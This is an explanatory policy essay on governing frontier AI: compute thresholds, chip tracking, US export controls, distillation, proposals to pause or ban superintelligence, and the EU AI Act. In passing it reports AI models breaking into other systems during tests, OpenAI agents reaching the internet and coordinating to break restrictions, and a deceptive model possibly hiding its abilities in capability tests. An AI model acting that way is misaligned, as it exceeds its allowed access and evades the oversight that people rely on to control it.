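AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

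This broadly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although half a year is slightly more than they allowed. But this measure of lag only shows which older models the followers have caught up with. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 did not match them in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns for related reasons that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have matched.

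Epoch AI's data give less support to the idea of controlling AI through chips. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the index after about 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148.2 the following January with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as much. Epoch AI labels its estimate of Grok 4's training compute speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, if other developers can match a model half a year later with a small fraction of the computing power, a limit on chips would have to keep tightening to have the same effect.

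### Did the followers copy the leaders?

These lags arose under permissive rules. Developers could publish their models' parameters, and the American companies widely sold access to their best models. A stricter policy might lengthen the lags, particularly if the followers depend on that access.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies allege that the companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Moonshot allegedly used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its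 Kimi K3 model.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. If they are right, public knowledge explains less of the catching up than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, and part of Moonshot's apparent saving in computing power came from American models. The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, thought the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at detecting the practice.

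The evidence for "core" is weaker than the wording suggests. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share of the data, though well-chosen examples of reasoning can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. The agencies also place DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, and those models came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain the discrepancy.

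Distillation is also hard to stop without hurting sales, because copiers train on the same answers that customers pay for. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it.

The agencies' stated concern is American technological leadership, not terrorism or loss of control. Better defences against distillation could well extend the American lead, which would give hospitals more time to patch their systems. They would make a model's escape from an American laboratory less likely only if the company used the extra time for safety work, and it could just as easily use that time to build the next model.

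## How does control of computing power work?

A company that trains its model on a rival's answers still needs chips to do the training. Governments can therefore restrict AI through the supply of computing power, or compute, even after the knowledge has spread. They can set a training-compute threshold, and either ban models that take more operations than that to train or impose duties on their developers. They can also limit who may buy advanced chips, track the chips, and verify what their owners use them for.

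### Why chips are easier to control than knowledge

Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a bottleneck in memory, in addition to ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor.

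Chips are also expensive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million. Chips can be counted too, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

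The cost of training also limits how much a regulator has to oversee. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold on computing power affects almost no one else.

### Which models cross the line?

The European Commission (2025) gives developers a simple formula for a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters for every token:

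C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

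6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶, which California later adopted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares the order with the AI Act.

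| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Consequence of crossing it | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A ban on the training run | 6.3 times the limit |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | 63% of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government | 6.3% of the threshold |

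A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU's threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and the American one at about 240 trillion.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), written by the developer of two sparse models, explains that P is the number of active parameters for these models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half as much as the dense model needs, although V3 is almost ten times as large. Counting every parameter would raise V3's figure to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold.

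Developers can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, as long as they allow for chips running below peak speed. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 15 days.

The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 per cent of the true figure, measured against the estimate. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100. But a developer that distils a large model into a small one may leave out the compute that trained the large one. This simplifies the calculation, but it further lowers the reported compute for distillation, which is already one of the least compute-intensive ways to make a capable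 model.

### Finding and watching the chips

Regulators currently rely on developers to report their own compute figures, but a treaty between rival states would need an independent technical check on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no such check in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory reviewed eight proposals for such checks. They think tracking new chips is feasible because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to an approved data centre, and governments could stop production if the tracking failed.

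Checking how a known data centre uses its chips also looks feasible. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Chips could carry firmware that limits what they do until an authority renews their licence. If inspectors were still unsure, they could have the data centre's power cut off.

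Hidden chips are the hardest part of controlling computing power. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building in satellite images. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The table summarises these findings and shows how long each cluster would need to reach the three thresholds at half its peak speed.

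| H100 chips | What a satellite could see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial cooling | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing distinctive | 234 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |

A limit of 10²⁶ is therefore much easier to police than one of 10²⁴. Breaking the higher limit within eight months would require a cluster that satellites can probably spot. A thousand chips in an ordinary building could break the lower one in just over three weeks, which helps explain why the draft treaty would require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

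The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their targets may also try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, which may well be the harder problem.

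### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has relied mostly on export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell China chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from its criteria, which brought the H800 under the controls.

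In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the rule also contained a training-compute threshold. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of the most compute-intensive closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

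President Trump then changed the policy on sales to China several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It allowed sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

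None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A Chinese developer could train a model in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

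According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these could train the 70-billion-parameter model in a little over six months but would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count as one, so a customer can't get under the threshold just by splitting a cluster between buildings.

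The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt in those five countries if the required reports are filed. Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Have the controls worked?

Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get legally, and that some get past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case over a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

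The clearest reports of delays to Chinese AI models are recent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who know the companies' plans. They said Z.ai had meant to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. They also said Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reports that Washington is restricting chips while American AI companies clamp down on distillation.

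Only part of this evidence is about chips, since one source attributed Z.ai's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The article appeared a week after the new rule took effect, and its claims that the rule might push the release into 2027 and that Moonshot's gap would be longer were forecasts. The rental market showed early signs of change. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent from its level at the end of October, and Asian data centres started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

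Scarcity also gives companies a reason to use chips more efficiently. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. If that is right, tighter controls may hold China back less than would be expected from chip numbers alone. The controls still matter, because a company that uses its chips well could do even more with ten times as many.

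### What are the controls for?

The November rule fits the successor framing on three of the four markers used to classify a rule. It regulates chips, a quantity of compute triggers it, and the government can refuse permission. It does not fit on the fourth marker, the official rationale. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. These are all things that people might do with AI, and the bureau is concerned with which people might do them.

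The exemptions also suggest that BIS worries more about who uses AI than about AI escaping control. The rule does not restrict compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. It also treats the same chip in the same Malaysian building differently depending on whether the customer is American or Chinese. Someone who feared an uncontrollable AI would worry about both customers, and probably more about the American one, which is likely to have the stronger model. During Anthropic's tests, models broke into other people's systems, and American export controls do not stop the company that made those models from buying chips at home.

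Commercial aims also shape the controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, presents it as compatible with spreading American technology abroad for legitimate business. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, so it implies no belief in a successor.) Morrison Foerster describe the controls since 2022 as part of an economic and military struggle with China over civilian and military AI. The H200 decision is hard to explain any other way, since a 25 per cent share of revenue might compensate the Treasury for lost advantage but does nothing to prevent loss of control.

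Biden's 2023 order came closer to the successor framing. The models it covered included those that could evade human control through deception, but it asked developers only for information. Scher and colleagues say that fear of AI takeover is the main reason for the treaty they propose, which would limit American and Chinese companies alike. Their plan depends on the United States and China leading it together. Export controls that aim to keep China behind may make such a treaty harder to reach, even though the controls and the treaty would need many of the same methods for tracking chips.

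### Can a fixed threshold keep up?

A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years, less than half the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while models with abilities that once worried the regulator fall below it.

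If the regulator lowers the threshold to keep up, inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system do.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* finds that Biden's order left it unclear whether fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) counted towards the total. The AI Act probably counts it. *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats a list of ways to reach frontier ability without crossing a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and running the model with more compute.

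The biggest gap in rules based on training compute is the compute a model uses at run time. A dense model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training total stays the same. Limits on chips address this better because they restrict how many copies of a model someone can run and for how long. BIS says its rule covers chips for running advanced models as well as training them.

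Supporters of thresholds mostly accept these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that thresholds may work best as an easy initial filter for picking out developers for closer scrutiny. The EU uses its threshold in roughly this way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can argue that it is not among the most capable, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also says regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, and suggests using capability tests to do so.

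This is a good reply for a regulator concerned with products. A threshold that catches too many models means some paperwork and testing for their developers, so the regulator can set it low and clear the harmless ones. Cheaper training and longer reasoning, which can make the threshold miss models it should catch, matter less if officials test a sample of the models below it.

The reply is weaker if the danger arises inside the laboratory. A deceptive model could hide its abilities in a capability test, but it could not affect a compute estimate made before training. A regulator who feared loss of control could use the estimate to choose which training runs to watch, then require tests at intervals during those runs. The regulator would still need some way to notice a dangerous run whose estimate fell below the threshold.

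## What do proposals to pause or ban frontier AI assume?

A regulator who cannot tell in advance which large training runs are dangerous could stop all of them. Campaigners asked for this in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter signed by Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

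*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of a later bill, quotes the letter's reasons. One was the fear of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is the successor framing. The letter also cited propaganda and the automation of jobs, but no leading laboratory paused.

The signatories wanted the six months used to write shared safety rules, but they set no test that the rules had to pass before training resumed. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, sets no time limit and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement passed 100,000 signatures within a few months. The institute lists both Steve Bannon, once Donald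 Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as signatories. The statement is one sentence long, which probably made it easier for people with such different politics to agree. It doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge whether there is consensus, or whether companies would have to stop anything they are doing now.

### A bill with a pause and a ban

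Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes the act's two main restrictions. It would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department.

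People who think advanced AI needs a competent regulator, as aircraft do, could support the pause. The ban goes further than the 2025 statement by assuming that no rules could ever make superintelligence acceptable. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, supports an AI agency and accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that only the United States observes.

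Superintelligence is also difficult to define. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might count as artificial general intelligence. Under that definition, a court could have ruled that a product already on sale was an illegal superintelligence. The later version requires a system to exceed human performance, but Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Models already show some deception, so the ban's reach would depend largely on how strictly the department interpreted the list.

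The threshold for the pause, by contrast, covers too little. It would exclude the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same as Grok 4 but took far less computation to train.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, argue from both framings. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than a food truck, which treats AI as a product. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they also point to loss of control. They say more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their current models, which supports a pause. But a permanent ban assumes that nobody will ever be able to contain a superintelligence, and the incident is much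 weaker evidence for that.

Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

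### A treaty between the United States and China

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The two would be the first members of its executive council, which could act only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system day to day.

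| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, after the developer has disclosed its code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

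Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Hobbyists rarely own that many chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the thresholds. Using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

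Limits on chips would not be enough, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues put the decline at a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers.

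Treaty members would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so officials would not have to prove what the developer intended.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. They admit that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that it might fail, because leaders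 who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends the halt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as a fallback |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
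| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more | A working department with rules | Prison and corporate penalties |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Nothing | The same, and destruction of the system |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and related research | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | Inspections, sanctions, disruption of projects |

The treaty's permission to run existing models may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained it, which would require more invasive inspections. Anthropic now reports that its models increasingly do its research.

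The Future of Life Institute has since asked for a halt to this use of AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to limit it until research has made it safe, and meanwhile to invest in the verification technology that a deal between the United States and China would need. A limit on how companies use their models could address a danger that a training threshold misses. But it would be hard to define, since an AI that fixes an engineer's code at one of these companies is already helping to build its successor.

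### Who else might want a halt?

Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear that a misaligned AI would take over. They argue that people who don't share this fear could also support a halt. The extent to which that is true depends on what those people worry about.

The treaty would only partly help someone worried about jobs, because companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. A halt would stop stronger models from threatening more jobs and give governments time to prepare. But that person would want the halt to end once workers had enough protection, even if no one had solved alignment.

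The argument from misuse is stronger. Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough, because some weapons, probably including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. The argument doesn't assume that AI acts for itself, and the slow repairs since Project Glasswing began in April 2026 support it. But someone who feared only misuse could let a well-guarded laboratory keep training models, as long as it controlled who used them.

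*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The first two would remain even if every system obeyed its owner. Automated weapons raise the risk of war by leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. And a country that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may strike first. These dangers support limits that bind both countries. A pause by only one would do less, and might make that country more afraid of being overtaken.

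Only the successor framing gives a reason to stop every developer in every country, however careful or secure, until someone shows how to control superintelligence. The other worries support pauses with more exceptions and different conditions for lifting them.

Barnett and Scher propose a step that assumes less. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop AI development quickly, and decide later whether to use it. Supporters need only think that governments might one day want to stop. But they would have to accept much of the surveillance that a halt requires before anyone had decided that a halt was necessary.

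### Data centres and codes

Some pauses have little to do with superintelligence. Local governments in the United States have paused the construction of data centres because of their demands on land, water and electricity. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected that a planned data centre might endanger their drinking water. Such a moratorium can be reasonable even if AI is harmless, and it still serves the city's purpose if the company builds elsewhere.

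Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national version in March 2026. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, their bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including high-density sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts, until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the two wanted to buy time for federal rules, and connects the bill to an energy crisis. The bill's summary also cites the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, so it adds the fear of losing control of AI to more ordinary complaints.

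A ban on new data centres would be a slow way to prevent superintelligence, because companies could keep using the ones they had. A data centre with 20,000 H100s, drawing about 20 megawatts, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly four months.

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

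The request is for two companies to halt a field of research, whatever the size of the model. The danger comes from people who might use the results, so the request doesn't need to assume that AI will escape control. But it relies on others not finding the same weaknesses soon, which a halt at two companies can't ensure.

### Is a 10 per cent risk enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry, for example, to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

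The 10 per cent figure is weakly supported. In one 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies, since forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate the risk.

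But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, and the argument doesn't need a figure as large as 10 per cent. Suppose a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1 per cent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would cost 12 million lives. If superintelligence would otherwise have a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people, and the halt removed a fraction *r* of that risk, it would save more lives than it cost when

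*p* × *r* × 8 billion > 12 million.

The halt would be worthwhile if *p* exceeded 0.15 per cent, assuming it removed the whole risk, or 0.75 per cent if it removed only a fifth. In the second case, an estimate of 10 per cent could be 13 times too high and the halt would still be worthwhile. The medical figures are invented, but they show why doubts about the exact probability don't refute the argument, although someone who puts the risk at one in a million can still reject it.

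The 10 per cent figure leaves out two other conditions for a halt to be worthwhile. The halt has to reduce the risk, and it must not cause another disaster of similar size. If enforcement carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would add 10 million expected deaths. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, but that depends on the major powers wanting the halt.

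### Consent, evasion and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that restrict people on the basis of a forecast others can reasonably reject. Their objection is stronger against prison sentences and research bans than against the licensing rules they had in mind. Under a research ban, a scientist could break the law by finding a cheaper way to train models, without building anything dangerous.

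Supporters of a halt reply that companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Under the 2025 statement, developers would need public support before going ahead. Casar similarly argues that no other industry sets rules according to its own tolerance for risk. These are good reasons for a legislature to decide, and the Sanders–Casar bill at least goes through one. But they don't show that the public has chosen a ban, and a petition can't show that either.

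Sanders's office cites past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The companies have therefore accepted that some development should stop, and the dispute with them is mostly about who decides when.

Evasion is a more practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A developer that caught up would still have to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, and it might be slower if it had relied on copying newer American models. Even so, a halt lasting decades requires nearly every country to take part, and Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations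 in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that few people inside the coalition could break the research ban. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Investigators could plausibly interview that many people. But interviews can't reveal what a model is doing. If models can do the research themselves, inspectors would have to examine the work running on permitted chips.

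The treaty would also give a few officials a great deal of power. They could decide who trained models, inspect private code and data, and keep track of scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to spread slowly through many companies and institutions, in which case the danger that would justify the officials' power would not arise.

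## Is the EU AI Act product law, risk law or both?

The European Union's AI Act lets officials question developers of frontier AI, test their models and, in an extreme case, take a model off the European market, but the EU has not tried to halt frontier AI. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators elsewhere had settled for ethics guidelines and recommendations.

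The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and borrowed its structure from the EU's product-safety law, under which a manufacturer has to show that a toy or a lift meets safety requirements before selling it. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. The rules in this chapter depend mostly on how capable a model is, whereas the original rules depend mostly on what people use AI for.

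### How a recruitment tool gets its CE marking

If a company wants to sell software that ranks job applications, its duties under the Act depend on the software's intended purpose, meaning the use the company itself describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, along with education, credit scoring and policing, so the software falls into the strictest class the Act allows on the market. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). Chatbot providers mostly just have to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine, and spam filter providers have almost no duties.

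*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But a company that makes a hiring tool doesn't estimate either to find out the tool's risk class, because lawmakers made that judgement for all hiring tools when they wrote the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company can still argue that its tool does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format, if it documents the argument and registers the tool. This exception doesn't cover software that profiles people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling.

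The company then has to identify and reduce risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design the software so that a person can override it. It demonstrates that it has met these requirements in a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for a hiring tool. Independent inspectors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already needed outside approval. Finally, the company signs a declaration, adds the CE marking (also found on toys) and enters the tool in an EU database.

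An employer who uses the tool is a deployer and must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers' representatives about the tool. If the tool is found to reject women more often than equally qualified men, the national market surveillance authority can demand documents, order a correction, or have the tool withdrawn or recalled. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

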